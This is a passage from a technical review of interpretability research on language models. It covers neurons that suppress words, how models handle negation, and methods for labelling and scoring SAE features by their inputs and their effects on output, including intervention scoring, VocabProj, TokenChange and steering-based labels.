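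Self-repair, in which later units offset a removal, hides effects in a similar way. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds the hidden backup units by removing the main ones first. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most of this compensation is opposition that was already present before the removal. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They weakened and then reversed the signal from such "core" neurons in steps, and measured the contribution of 81 later neurons and other output directions. The contributions of 68 of them changed roughly linearly with the core's signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction.

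One Llama neuron that Ahmad and colleagues tested has "lie", "lies" and "lying" at the bottom of its word list. In the intact model, it slightly opposed the right verdict, contributing −0.10 logits to the margin. When the core's signal was reversed strongly enough, it supported the right verdict, contributing +0.25. Testing only the intact model would have made the neuron look weak and slightly harmful. Such opposition may be very common. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the contributions against a model's predicted word add up to a median of seven times the net contribution.

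Setting a neuron to zero may not be neutral either. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to 2 would remove the difference between them. Setting it to 0, below even the false statement's value, would signal falsehood more strongly than the false statement does. Similarly, if the activations of the two "fractions" neurons are rarely near zero, part of the jump to 0.74 may come from losing a constant offset that the rest of the model relies on.

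### Negation works more by promotion

A prompt containing "not" seems a natural place to look for suppression, because the model has to avoid the word it would otherwise predict. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two ways a model might complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It could promote animals in general and suppress amphibians, which they call suppression, or it could first build a representation of "not an amphibian" that then promotes words such as "dog", which they call construction.

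They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts with and without the negation. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer to the wrong one in 95.2 percent of the prompts without the negation and 50.5 percent of those with it. Still, adding the negation shifted the model's preference in the right direction in 97.4 percent of pairs, so some part of the model was processing it.

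To find that part, they restricted attention in a few layers at a time, so that the last position could attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this around layer 14. Restricting attention from layer 17 onwards raised accuracy to 67.8 percent, because later heads were promoting the wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues then projected the attention output of layers 10 to 18 onto the vocabulary and used a judge model to check whether each layer's ten most promoted tokens included any related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". The judge model identified such a token in at least one layer for over 80 percent of the examples. When they applied the same method to the most suppressed tokens, it identified words related to the concept itself, such as "Europeans" and "europe" for "not Europe", in just over 30 percent. Both counts peaked at layer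 14.

The 80 and 30 percent figures measure how often the lists contain a recognisable word, not how far the logits move. The comparison also favours construction, since far more words are related to "not in Asia" than to "Asia". Under the judge's lenient instructions, "Remaining" counted as evidence of "not biodegradable". Looking at a whole layer's attention output may also hide the effect of a single suppressing head. But a lenient judge is unlikely to explain the peak at layer 14, because restricting attention also did the most damage there.

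Zhou and colleagues found a similar result when they inspected SAE features by hand. They examined about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts, choosing features for their contribution to the right answer over the wrong one, and found 13 interpretable features across eight prompts. One promoted "Win", "Windows" and ".exe" when the prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source. The tokens that the features suppressed most were largely uninterpretable.

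Older work on ordinary text had also found more promotion than suppression. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examined cases where a layer of GPT-2 neurons lowered the rank of the leading candidate word. The layer's ten largest contributions changed that word's score by an average of +0.1 each, so the word lost its place mostly because other words' scores rose more. The average hides some suppression, though, because the most negative of the ten contributions was −3.6.

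A model can also avoid a word by promoting it less. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that eight recent models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases when "not" was added to a question. When Gemma 3 12B succeeded, some heads attended less to "Spain" and so retrieved less of "Madrid", while some neurons promoted an alternative such as "Paris". Yoon and colleagues call this weaker retrieval "suppression", but the heads do not push "Madrid" down as L10H7 would, so "retrieves the capital" would still be the right label for them.

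### Putting suppression into words

The unreadable lists that Zhou and colleagues found may have the same cause as the failure of amplification. This is an argument from how training works, and nobody has tested it here. The derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong word's logit equals that word's probability. If the probability is 0.00001, a feature that lowers the word further barely changes the loss, so stray tokens can collect at the bottom of the list. A stray token at the top increases the loss more as soon as the feature makes it likely.

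Some suppressed lists are readable. Of 15 Llama directions that Ahmad and colleagues list, six have clear words at the bottom, such as "wrong" or "illusion", and mostly fragments at the top. They chose directions with words about truth or falsehood at either end, so this doesn't show how common readable suppressed lists are. All six are gated neurons, whose activation can be negative, in which case they would promote the words at the bottom. SAE features avoid this ambiguity because their activations are normally never negative, but Zhou and colleagues couldn't interpret most of the features' suppressed lists.

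A description of a suppressing unit therefore needs more than the unit's word list. Shilov and colleagues had their labelling model describe what each group does, what a typical prompt looks like, and what happens to the prediction without the group. For the two neurons in layer 29, the last part would be that the model predicts "fractions" instead.

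## A Gemma feature that promotes words about reputation, and scoring labels by intervention

Some features are hard to describe by their inputs but easy to describe by their effect on the output, such as feature 157 in layer 32 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the texts that activate it, but when they amplified it, the model wrote words associated with reputation. Its label scored only 0.6 at detection, where guessing gives 0.5. Labels for SAEs of this size in the same model had a median score of 0.74, and three quarters scored at least 0.63.

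The feature is active where the next word is likely to be about reputation. Two invented examples are "The scandal badly damaged the company's" and "Among surgeons she is widely". These texts share no word or topic, so to find the pattern, an explainer model would have to work out how each one continues.

The pattern alone doesn't show that the feature promotes these words, since the GPT-2 neurons that suppress years are also most active just before a year. The evidence for promotion comes from intervening on the feature.

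### Output features

Paulo and colleagues (2024) define an output feature as one that gives the model's output a property that is easy to explain in natural language. The definition doesn't mention inputs, so an output feature may also have a good input-based label. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which requires that amplifying the feature raise the probability of the top tokens in its vocabulary projection. A feature that affects the output through later layers could meet only the broader definition.

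One reason Paulo and colleagues give for describing such features by their effects is that the effects can be simpler to explain. To explain when feature 157 is active, an explainer model has to approximate everything Gemma computes before that point, which gets harder as models become more capable. The feature's effect may still be as simple as promoting words about reputation. This advantage depends on the effect being consistent, which it is not for features that help copy words from the prompt.

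The other reason is that the evidence is causal. Someone who wants to steer a model needs to know what amplifying a feature will do, and a correlation between the feature and a topic isn't enough to predict that. Paulo and colleagues cite *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* in support, along with arguments that causal evidence is more reliable when the kind of text changes.

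### How intervention scoring works

Unlike detection and fuzzing, intervention scoring compares a label with the text the model writes when someone amplifies the feature:

1. Take a text that activates the feature and cut it off at the first token where the feature is active. This is the prompt.
2. Let the model continue the prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once while adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream, from the last token of the prompt onwards.
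3. Show a judge model each text, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. Record the probability that the judge gives to the label as the words that complete the statement.
4. Subtract the log-probability of the label after the normal text from its log-probability after the altered text, and average the differences over all prompts.

In symbols, the score is

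S = average over prompts of [log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

where z is the label and p is the judge model's probability. Surprisal is minus the log-probability, so S measures how much less surprising the label becomes when the judge reads the altered text. Paulo and colleagues used 30 prompts per feature. Their judge was Llama 3.1 8B in its base version, without chat training, because its probabilities are better calibrated.

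Suppose the label is "reputation" and there are only three prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Probability of the label after normal text | Probability after altered text | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | +3.00 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1% | +1.61 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.25% | −0.69 |

The score is the average of the last column, 1.30, which corresponds to the label becoming about 3.7 times as likely. On the third prompt, the normal text may already have been about reputation. This could happen often with feature 157, which is active where such words are likely. Because the score measures only the change, it can understate the effect of a feature that promotes words the model would probably have written anyway.

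Because the score can be negative, it could in principle reveal that a label names the right topic but the wrong direction of effect. Suppose someone labels a year-suppressing neuron "years" and amplifies it on a prompt where a year is likely. If the altered text contains fewer years, the judge's probability for the label might fall from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, which contributes −1.39 to the score. This drop would not appear on a prompt where years were unlikely anyway, so it helps that the prompts come from texts that activate the unit.

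Paulo and colleagues did not use the score in this way, and their procedure is poorly suited to finding suppression. Their explainer model, also Llama 3.1 8B, writes each label from ten prompts of the same kind and the tokens whose logits rose most on each. For the year-suppressing neuron, it would see the words that replaced the years. The judge's statement also refers only to an amplified amount of something, so a label such as "fewer years" does not fit it naturally.

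### Matching the strength of interventions

Any direction looks interpretable if a large enough multiple of it is added to the residual stream. When the added vector is much longer than everything else in the stream, little else remains after normalization, and the model predicts nearly the same words after every prompt. An explainer model can easily describe those words, and the judge will rate the description as likely, even if the direction is random.

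Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they define by their effect on the model's predictions:

strength = average over prompts of KL(normal next-word probabilities ‖ altered next-word probabilities)

If two words are equally likely and an intervention changes their probabilities to 80 and 20 percent, the KL divergence is 0.22. If it changes them to 95 and 5 percent, the divergence is 0.83. For each feature, the researchers searched for the multiple of its direction that brought the average divergence within 10 percent of a chosen target. A few features missed the target because a larger multiple doesn't always produce a larger divergence.

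Vectors of equal length can have very different effects, although adding them would be simpler. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) distorted the residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B by the same amount in two ways. Suppressing three features together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions, while pushing in random directions did so in 6 of 2,400.

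Equal KL divergence also has limits, because it measures how far the predictions move but not which words they move towards. An entropy neuron could reach the target divergence without favouring any topic. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) matched steering directions by their KL divergence on neutral sentences, but they warn that these directions may still disrupt a particular task to different degrees. Paulo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring the divergence on the prompts they use for scoring.

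Results also depend on the KL target. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adopted KL matching for a different test, in which a judge model picks a feature's steered texts out of three sets. They used targets of 0.25 and 0.5, and the text degenerated more at the higher one. Stronger steering can also change the kind of effect a feature has. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose top-activating inputs contain disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. With the feature moderately amplified, the model instead adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, no disclaimers remained. Because a label that scores well at one strength may fail at another, it helps to score features at several targets, as Paulo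 and colleagues did.

### Results in Gemma 2 9B

The experiment had two controls. For random features, Paulo and colleagues built an SAE from 131,072 random directions and kept only the 50 most active on each token. For random labels, they shuffled the real labels among the features, separately for each layer and strength.

In layer 32, real features scored higher than random ones, especially under stronger interventions. The researchers had matched the intervention strengths, so the real features scored higher because their effects on the output were easier to put into words, not because they were larger. The explainer model's labels also scored higher than shuffled ones, so the judge was not simply assigning a higher probability to any label after unusual text.

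Scores were higher in later layers, probably because fewer layers remained to transform what the feature added. Random features had no describable effect even there. Scores were low for all features in early layers, but those features may still have effects that depend on the prompt or don't fit into a short label and eight tokens of text.

Outscoring random directions is also a weak test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while holding some of their weights at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored about the same as fully trained ones on an input-based interpretability measure (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues did not run intervention scoring, and the random SAE that Paulo and colleagues used was untrained. Still, the results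 suggest that a feature can pass tests of this kind without being a unit that the model uses.

### A slight negative correlation with fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues also compared each feature's intervention score with its fuzzing score. In layer 32, the two scores had a slight negative correlation, and many features with poor fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe. This suggests that a low input-based score is not enough reason to dismiss a feature as uninterpretable. A search that kept only features with good input-based labels would probably discard feature 157.

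The fuzzing score is for a label written from the texts that activate the feature, and the intervention score is for a label written from the tokens the feature promotes. The correlation is therefore between how easy a feature's inputs are to describe and how easy its effects are to describe. It doesn't show that labels which describe inputs well describe outputs badly.

A result from one layer of one model also doesn't establish a general rule. Paulo and colleagues found little correlation in early layers, where intervention scores were uniformly low, or in layer 41, the last layer, where they could not explain its absence. If describable inputs and describable effects generally excluded each other, one would expect to see that clearly in the last layer, where features are closest to the output.

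The fuzzing scores may be imperfect too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models used as judges. Chen reconstructed the marks because Neuronpedia had not stored them. Only a few test items could show whether the judges relied on this shortcut, and those items gave no sign that they did. Random errors in the scores would usually pull a correlation towards zero, so they would not by themselves explain a negative one.

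Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by input-based interpretability and by how well their features steered the model. The two rankings had a weak positive correlation of 0.30, so they agreed on roughly 65 percent of pairs of SAEs. The correlation fell to about zero when they considered the gain from selecting the features that most changed the model's confidence. These results don't contradict the finding in layer 32, because an SAE with better labels on average can still contain many features for which only the inputs or only the outputs can be described.

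A better way to look for a trade-off is to test the same label against both the feature's inputs and its effect on the output. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for features in two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The input score is the percentage of labels for which texts written to fit the label activated the feature more than other texts did. The output score is the percentage of labels that a judge model correctly matched to texts generated while steering the feature, where guessing gives 33 percent.

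| Source of the labels | Input score, first layer tested | Output score, first layer tested | Input score, second layer tested | Output score, second layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini | 62.7 | 62.7 | 70.3 | 57.3 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 77.0 | 63.3 | 86.3 | 64.0 |
| SAEExplainer | 77.3 | 71.0 | 84.3 | 72.3 |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 raised the input scores in the two layers by 14 and 16 points but the output scores by only 1 and 7. SAEExplainer, a model that writes labels directly from feature vectors, had about the same input scores as GPT-5 and output scores about 8 points higher. Its training rewarded labels only for describing what activates the feature, so it was not optimized for output scores. In these two layers, better input descriptions did not make output descriptions worse, but a large gain in input score could come with almost no gain in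 output score.

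## Describing features by the words they promote: VocabProj and TokenChange

Some features make sense only when you know both what activates them and what they promote. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that promotes "war". The word alone suggests armies, but together with the inputs it points to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

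Feature 19-MLP-16K/5635 in Gemma-2-2B is similar. It is number 5,635 of roughly 16,000 features in an SAE trained on the output of layer 19's MLP (multilayer perceptron, the usual name for a layer of neurons). "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening" activate it most, and its input-based label refers to political events and milestones. But it promotes "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". A blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives "election year" and "inauguration day" as examples of what the feature helps produce. Amplifying it to get more text about politics would probably produce calendar words instead.

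Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, to help labelling pipelines automatically capture a feature's effect on the output. Both replace the top-activating inputs in the explainer model's prompt with a list of tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses.

### How the two methods work

VocabProj projects a vector v onto the vocabulary, computing w = W_U LayerNorm(v), where v is a neuron's output direction or an SAE feature's decoder row. LayerNorm rescales v to a standard length, so w shows which tokens v promotes but not how strongly. The explainer model, GPT-4o mini, then writes one description from the 50 tokens with the highest entries in w and the 50 with the lowest.

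The researchers also tried projecting an SAE feature's encoder column instead of its decoder row, and using the embedding matrix instead of the unembedding matrix. The decoder row with the unembedding matrix did best overall, but the margins and samples were small. They chose between these variants by how well the descriptions predicted the feature's inputs, even though the method is meant to describe outputs.

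TokenChange intervenes on the model:

1. Run the model on 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and record all the logits at every position.
2. Run it again on the same excerpts with the feature's activation fixed at a high value.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, average the change in its logit over all positions and excerpts.
4. Give the explainer model the 20 tokens at each end of the resulting list.

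Suppose a feature in an early layer writes a direction that the unembedding maps to meaningless fragments, but neurons in later layers read that direction and raise the logit of "week". VocabProj would list the fragments, while TokenChange would list "week". TokenChange can also miss effects, because it uses random excerpts that may contain no passage where the feature would normally be active. If later layers raise the logit of "war" by 4 only after words such as "trade" and "bidding", and such words make up 1 percent of positions, the average change is 0.04.

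TokenChange averages logits, so it can detect suppression that would not show up in generated text. In the earlier "salt" example, amplifying the suppressing unit after "I think" hardly changed the text but lowered the logit of "salt" by 10. That drop would put "salt" at or near the bottom of TokenChange's list.

### What they cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing all the neurons in Gemma-2-2B from top-activating inputs takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, using 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens. VocabProj takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴, about 140 times fewer. For Gemma-2-27B, it takes about 250 times fewer.

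The published figure for TokenChange is lower still, at 9.9 × 10¹³ operations, but that seems too low for labelling every neuron. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so one pass over 1,024 tokens in a model with 2.6 billion parameters takes about 5 × 10¹² operations. The published figure therefore covers fewer than 20 passes, and each neuron needs its own pass because it has to be clamped separately. A single scan of a corpus records the activations of all neurons at once. By this arithmetic, TokenChange takes much less compute than the scan for a handful of features, but more once the number of features passes a point somewhere above 7,000.

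### Combining them with input-based labels

The researchers call the standard method, which uses top-activating inputs, MaxAct. They combined it with VocabProj and TokenChange in two ways. The raw ensemble puts the top-activating sentences and the token lists into one prompt, from which the explainer model writes a single description. The concatenated ensemble joins the separate descriptions from each method end to end. They also had a language model summarize the separate descriptions, which gave worse results throughout.

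### A test for each side

In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A sentence's activation is the feature's highest value on any of its tokens. The description passes if the first five sentences have a higher average activation than the second five. Suppose the first five reach 4, 0, 6, 3 and 0, and the second five reach 0, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0. The averages are 2.6 and 0.1, so the description passes even though two of the first five sentences did not activate the feature.

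How often a useless description would pass depends on the kind of unit. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, and if it stays at zero on all ten sentences, the averages tie and the description fails. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so one average is nearly always higher, and a useless description would pass about half the time. Scores for neurons are therefore not comparable with scores for SAE features.

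In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four settings of the feature's activation, which gives 12 short texts. The researchers chose the settings by matching KL divergence, as in intervention scoring. They made two more sets of 12 in the same way from two random features. A judge model, again GPT-4o mini, reads the description and all three sets and picks the set that fits the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

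Both tests are coarse. The output test requires only that a description fit one set of texts better than two unrelated sets, so "time" might score as well as "units of the calendar". The test would be much harder to pass if the other two sets came from features with similar effects.

### Results by type of feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 40 features per layer from each SAE, for totals of 4,160 in Gemma-2-2B, 2,560 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,880 in GPT-2 Small. Some of the SAEs were trained on the residual stream and others on MLP outputs. They also sampled 2,560 neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of descriptions in three of these groups that passed each test. The 95 percent margins of error are two to three percentage points.

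| Features | Test | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three, raw | All three, concatenated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | Input | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 | 57.7 |
| | Output | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP | Input | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 | 31.6 |
| | Output | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | Input | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
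| | Output | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |

Among the single methods, MaxAct scores highest on the input test in every group. For Gemma's residual-stream features, the output-based descriptions beat MaxAct on the output test by six or seven points, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues expected. This lead understates the difference, because a judge who can't tell which texts are right will still guess correctly a third of the time. If a share q of the descriptions identify the right texts and the judge guesses on the rest, the score is q + (1 − q)/3. Solving for q gives 24 percent for MaxAct, 35 percent for VocabProj and 50 percent for the concatenated ensemble.

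With the same correction, MaxAct's 35.1 percent for Gemma's MLP features corresponds to a q of about 3 percent, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues found almost no evidence that the standard labels for these features describe what the features do to the text. VocabProj does little better, at 6 percent. The researchers suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, which may make their features hard to steer. A low score could then come from texts that show little of a feature's effect, as well as from bad descriptions.

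The paper's general claim that output-based descriptions beat input-based ones on the output test doesn't hold for Llama's residual-stream features. On these, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that MaxAct, an input-based method, scored 71.8 percent, well ahead of VocabProj and level with TokenChange. MaxAct's labels passed the output test more than twice as often as the input test, so an input test can also be a poor guide to whether a label is useful for steering.

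The Llama neurons follow the expected pattern more closely. On the output test, MaxAct scored 36.9 percent, VocabProj 45.8 and TokenChange 43.8. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested input-based labels from Transluce, a research organisation whose pipeline writes several candidate labels for each neuron and keeps the one that best predicts its activations. These labels had the highest score on the input test, 89.8 percent against 85.6 for MaxAct, but reached only 39 percent on the output test. Selecting the best input description improved the output score little, as did replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 in the SAEExplainer comparison.

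Adding more evidence usually helped, but the effect depended on how it was added. On the output test, the concatenated ensemble had the best score for all three groups in the table, but for the Llama neurons it fell slightly behind VocabProj alone. On the input test, concatenation cut the score for Gemma's MLP features from MaxAct's 50.4 percent to 31.6, probably because Gemini wrote some or all of its sentences about the words the feature promotes, which need not activate it. The judge in the output test has an easier task, since it only has to find some part of a long description that fits the texts. Anyone using these ensembles therefore has to decide in advance whether the feature's inputs or outputs matter more, or keep the two descriptions separate and label them.

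Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the raw combination of VocabProj and TokenChange scored 53.1 percent on the input test for Gemma's residual-stream features, 3.5 points behind MaxAct, without any search for top-activating inputs. For MLP features, the same combination scored 24.3 percent against MaxAct's 50.4. These output-based descriptions take little compute, but they can replace input-based labels only for the residual-stream features.

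### How the two descriptions relate

The researchers compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma features, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers, to see what each adds to the other. They left out TokenChange because its descriptions were often similar to VocabProj's.

| Relation | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | The promoted tokens closely resemble the activating ones |
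| Composition | 23% | The two describe different aspects, which make sense together |
| Abstraction | 23% | The promoted tokens express a broader concept than the inputs |
| Different | 13% | The two have no clear relation |

The "week" feature is an example of composition. Feature 10714, in the residual stream of layer 21, is an example of abstraction. The tokens it promotes suggest birdwatching in general, including spotting and recording species.

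They considered only descriptions that passed both tests, so the 13 percent can't simply be cases where one description was wrong. But this filter probably raises the share of similar pairs, since a description of one side is more likely to pass the other side's test when the two sides agree. Liu and colleagues, who counted a match only when the meanings were nearly identical, found fewer matches. The boundaries between their categories are unclear, since two researchers who independently sorted 40 features into matches, shifts and breaks agreed on 70 percent of them.

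Composition and abstraction are quite different problems for a user. With an abstraction, amplifying the feature produces roughly the expected topic, but broader. With a composition, the input-based label describes where the feature acts, and the output-based one describes what it adds there.

### Waking dead features

Some SAE features, called dead features, never activate on the texts used to label them, so they have no top-activating inputs and no input-based label. In some of Gemma-2's SAEs, up to 29 percent of features are dead. VocabProj and TokenChange can still describe these features because each one has a decoder row.

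Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma-2-2B features that were dead according to Neuronpedia and used these descriptions to look for inputs that would activate them. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the descriptions. The researchers also made 1,450 random combinations of tokens from both the promoted and suppressed ends of the two lists. They counted a feature as revived if any of these prompts activated it.

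They revived 491 residual-stream features, or 62 percent, but only 85 MLP features, or 9.1 percent. In the input test, output-based descriptions also described the inputs of residual-stream features much better than those of MLP features. This is probably because residual-stream features help to reconstruct what is already in the stream, while MLP features describe what a layer adds to it.

For 423 of the 576 revived features, the prompt that worked was just the marker that opens every text, followed by one token from the lists. Gemini's sentences account for only 70, so the written descriptions contributed little. The result supports the word lists only to the extent that random tokens would have revived fewer features. A single token straight after the opening marker is also an unusual context, so a feature active there may have no role in ordinary text.

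A feature could still look dead without being so. Liu and colleagues estimate that the text behind Neuronpedia's labels for these SAEs contains about 4.7 million tokens, while Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 entries. Many rare tokens will therefore appear only a few times or never. Liu and colleagues later used the two-token prompt for a systematic search, running the model on the opening marker followed by each of 255,994 tokens. One feature in layer 18 had 45 examples on Neuronpedia, mostly of the English word "the". They found that it was also active on Italian words such as "nella" and "nei", which mean "in the". None of the tokens they found in the search appeared in the 45 examples.

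In the same search, another feature in that layer stayed at zero on every token. When "Despite" came before the token, the feature activated on words such as "soundness" and "flawless". Some of the features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues failed to revive may also need a particular context, which a random mixture of promoted and suppressed tokens is unlikely to provide.

### Noise, position and depth

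Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy, and they compensate with large samples and several prompts per feature. This works for comparing methods, since errors that affect all of them equally cancel out over thousands of features. It is much less useful for checking a single description, which could pass by luck. The methods are also sensitive to the wording of the explainer model's prompt, so a better prompt might change their ranking.

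Both methods describe a feature by listing tokens, so they can't capture effects that have no natural expression in words. One example is a positional feature, which tracks how far into the text the model is. It still produces a list of 50 top tokens, and an explainer model will probably find a theme in it. The entropy neurons that rescale all the logits are another example. For such features, an output-based description is worse than none unless the method can also report that a list has no theme.

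As expected, VocabProj does worse on the output test in early layers and improves with depth. Liu and colleagues found that in the earliest layers of Gemma-2-2B, the projected tokens often resemble the ones that activate the feature, so even a sensible-looking list may only restate the input. In the middle layers, neither the inputs nor the projection reliably describes the feature's effect on the output.

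TokenChange also did badly in early layers, although it should be less affected by this problem because it runs the later layers. Liu and colleagues scored it on 100 residual-stream features, 20 from each of five layers. They measured how much of the total rise in logits a description accounted for, with a deduction for tokens whose logits fell. TokenChange scored 10.8 percent in layer 0 and 46.1 percent in layer 24, and averaged 27.8 percent. Their own system, DAFI, is a language-model agent that writes descriptions of a feature's inputs, its outputs and the link between them, tests them, and revises them for up to ten rounds. It averaged 66.7 percent, and its score varied little with depth.

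That comparison is less damaging to TokenChange than it appears, partly because TokenChange describes a feature's effects on random texts, while Liu and colleagues intervened on texts that activate the feature. DAFI also uses its output score from each round to revise its descriptions and raise the score. On a larger set of 250 features, which included those 100, its first drafts averaged 32.5 percent, close to TokenChange's result, and revision raised the average to 69.5 percent. A second judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 87.1 percent of the decisions about which descriptions passed, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lenient judge. But the second judge was given the same token changes, so its agreement doesn't show whether the descriptions would hold on other texts.

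### When the list mixes promoted and suppressed words

For units that suppress words, the most serious weakness is that Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not treat promoted and suppressed concepts separately. Each method gives the explainer model both the top and bottom of its list and gets one description back. This is harmless for a feature with clear words at the top and fragments at the bottom, but a suppressing unit has its clear words at the bottom.

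These methods could produce a misleading description of the GPT-2 neuron that makes years less likely. Nobody has reported testing them on this neuron, so this is a prediction from how they work. VocabProj would list unrelated words at the top and years at the bottom. The only theme an explainer model would find is years, so it could easily write "years and dates" without saying that the neuron suppresses them.

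This description would probably pass the input test, because Gemini would write sentences such as "The bridge opened in 1932", and the neuron is most active just before a year in the text.

The output test could also pass the description "years and dates". Two of the four activation settings are negative, and at those settings a neuron that normally lowers years raises them, so half of the texts could be full of dates. At a positive setting on "I think", lowering years changes almost nothing. The researchers would have to amplify the neuron very strongly to reach the required KL divergence, which would bring up whatever unrelated words are at the top of its list. Given these 12 texts, several of them with dates, and two sets from random neurons, a judge would have good reason to pick the right set for "years and dates". The description would then have passed both the input and output tests,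 even though amplifying the neuron would produce fewer dates.

Negative settings are realistic for gated neurons, but SAE features don't normally take negative values. In both cases the judge would need to know which texts came from positive settings and which from negative ones.

The output score that Liu and colleagues use for DAFI deals with part of this problem. They keep up to 30 tokens that rise most and 30 that fall most when they amplify the feature, and a judge marks the ones that the description covers. The score is

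S = (rise covered by the description − fall covered by the description) / total rise

In an invented example, a feature active on cats raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "Tuesday" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The description "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", which account for 5 of the total rise of 6, so it scores 5/6, or about 0.83. "Words for an animal's character" also covers "fierce", so the fall of 2 is deducted and it scores (5 − 2)/6 = 0.5. Liu and colleagues added this deduction because an earlier version, which counted only the tokens that rose, gave high scores to vague descriptions that covered everything.

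This method would give a low score to the mistaken description of the year-suppressing neuron. If amplifying the neuron lowers two years by 3 each and raises some unrelated words by 2 in total, "years and dates" covers none of the rise and all of the fall, so it scores (0 − 6)/2 = −3. But a correct description, such as "makes years less likely", would also fail. It covers none of the rise, so it scores zero at best, and Liu and colleagues require 0.5. DAFI would keep revising the description until it found a theme among the unrelated words or ran out of rounds.

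A unit that suppresses tokens needs a second description, based on the tokens at the bottom of the list and scored on which tokens become less likely. For the year neuron, the judge would then compare texts where a year was already likely, with and without the neuron. TokenChange already collects most of the evidence for this, because it records which logits fall and by how much.

### Asking a model what it sees

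The same idea works for images. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, in which a vision encoder turns a picture into vectors that a language model takes as input. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the encoders of two open models, Google's Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. To label a feature, they gave the encoder a blank white image, added a multiple of the feature's decoder row at every position, prompted the language model to describe the picture, and used its description as the label.

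This removes the token list. The model that reads the feature also describes its effect, so the method can cover textures and arrangements that no single token names. One label describes a blurred background that gives a sense of depth, and another describes lines converging in the distance.

For comparison, the language model also wrote labels from the five images that activated each feature most. These input-based labels can confuse a feature with its usual surroundings. For one feature, the top images led to "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features in each model on which the two methods' scores for locating the feature differed most. When a heatmap marked the active regions of the images, 125 of the 300 features in InternVL3 had a steering label that described a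 background and an input-based label that named an animal. When the researchers instead hid everything except the active regions, the number fell to 19. Much of the confusion therefore came from how they showed the images, and masking is an easy remedy. The count also treats the steering label as correct, so it could not attribute this error to steering, although the steering labels did fit the active regions well for these features.

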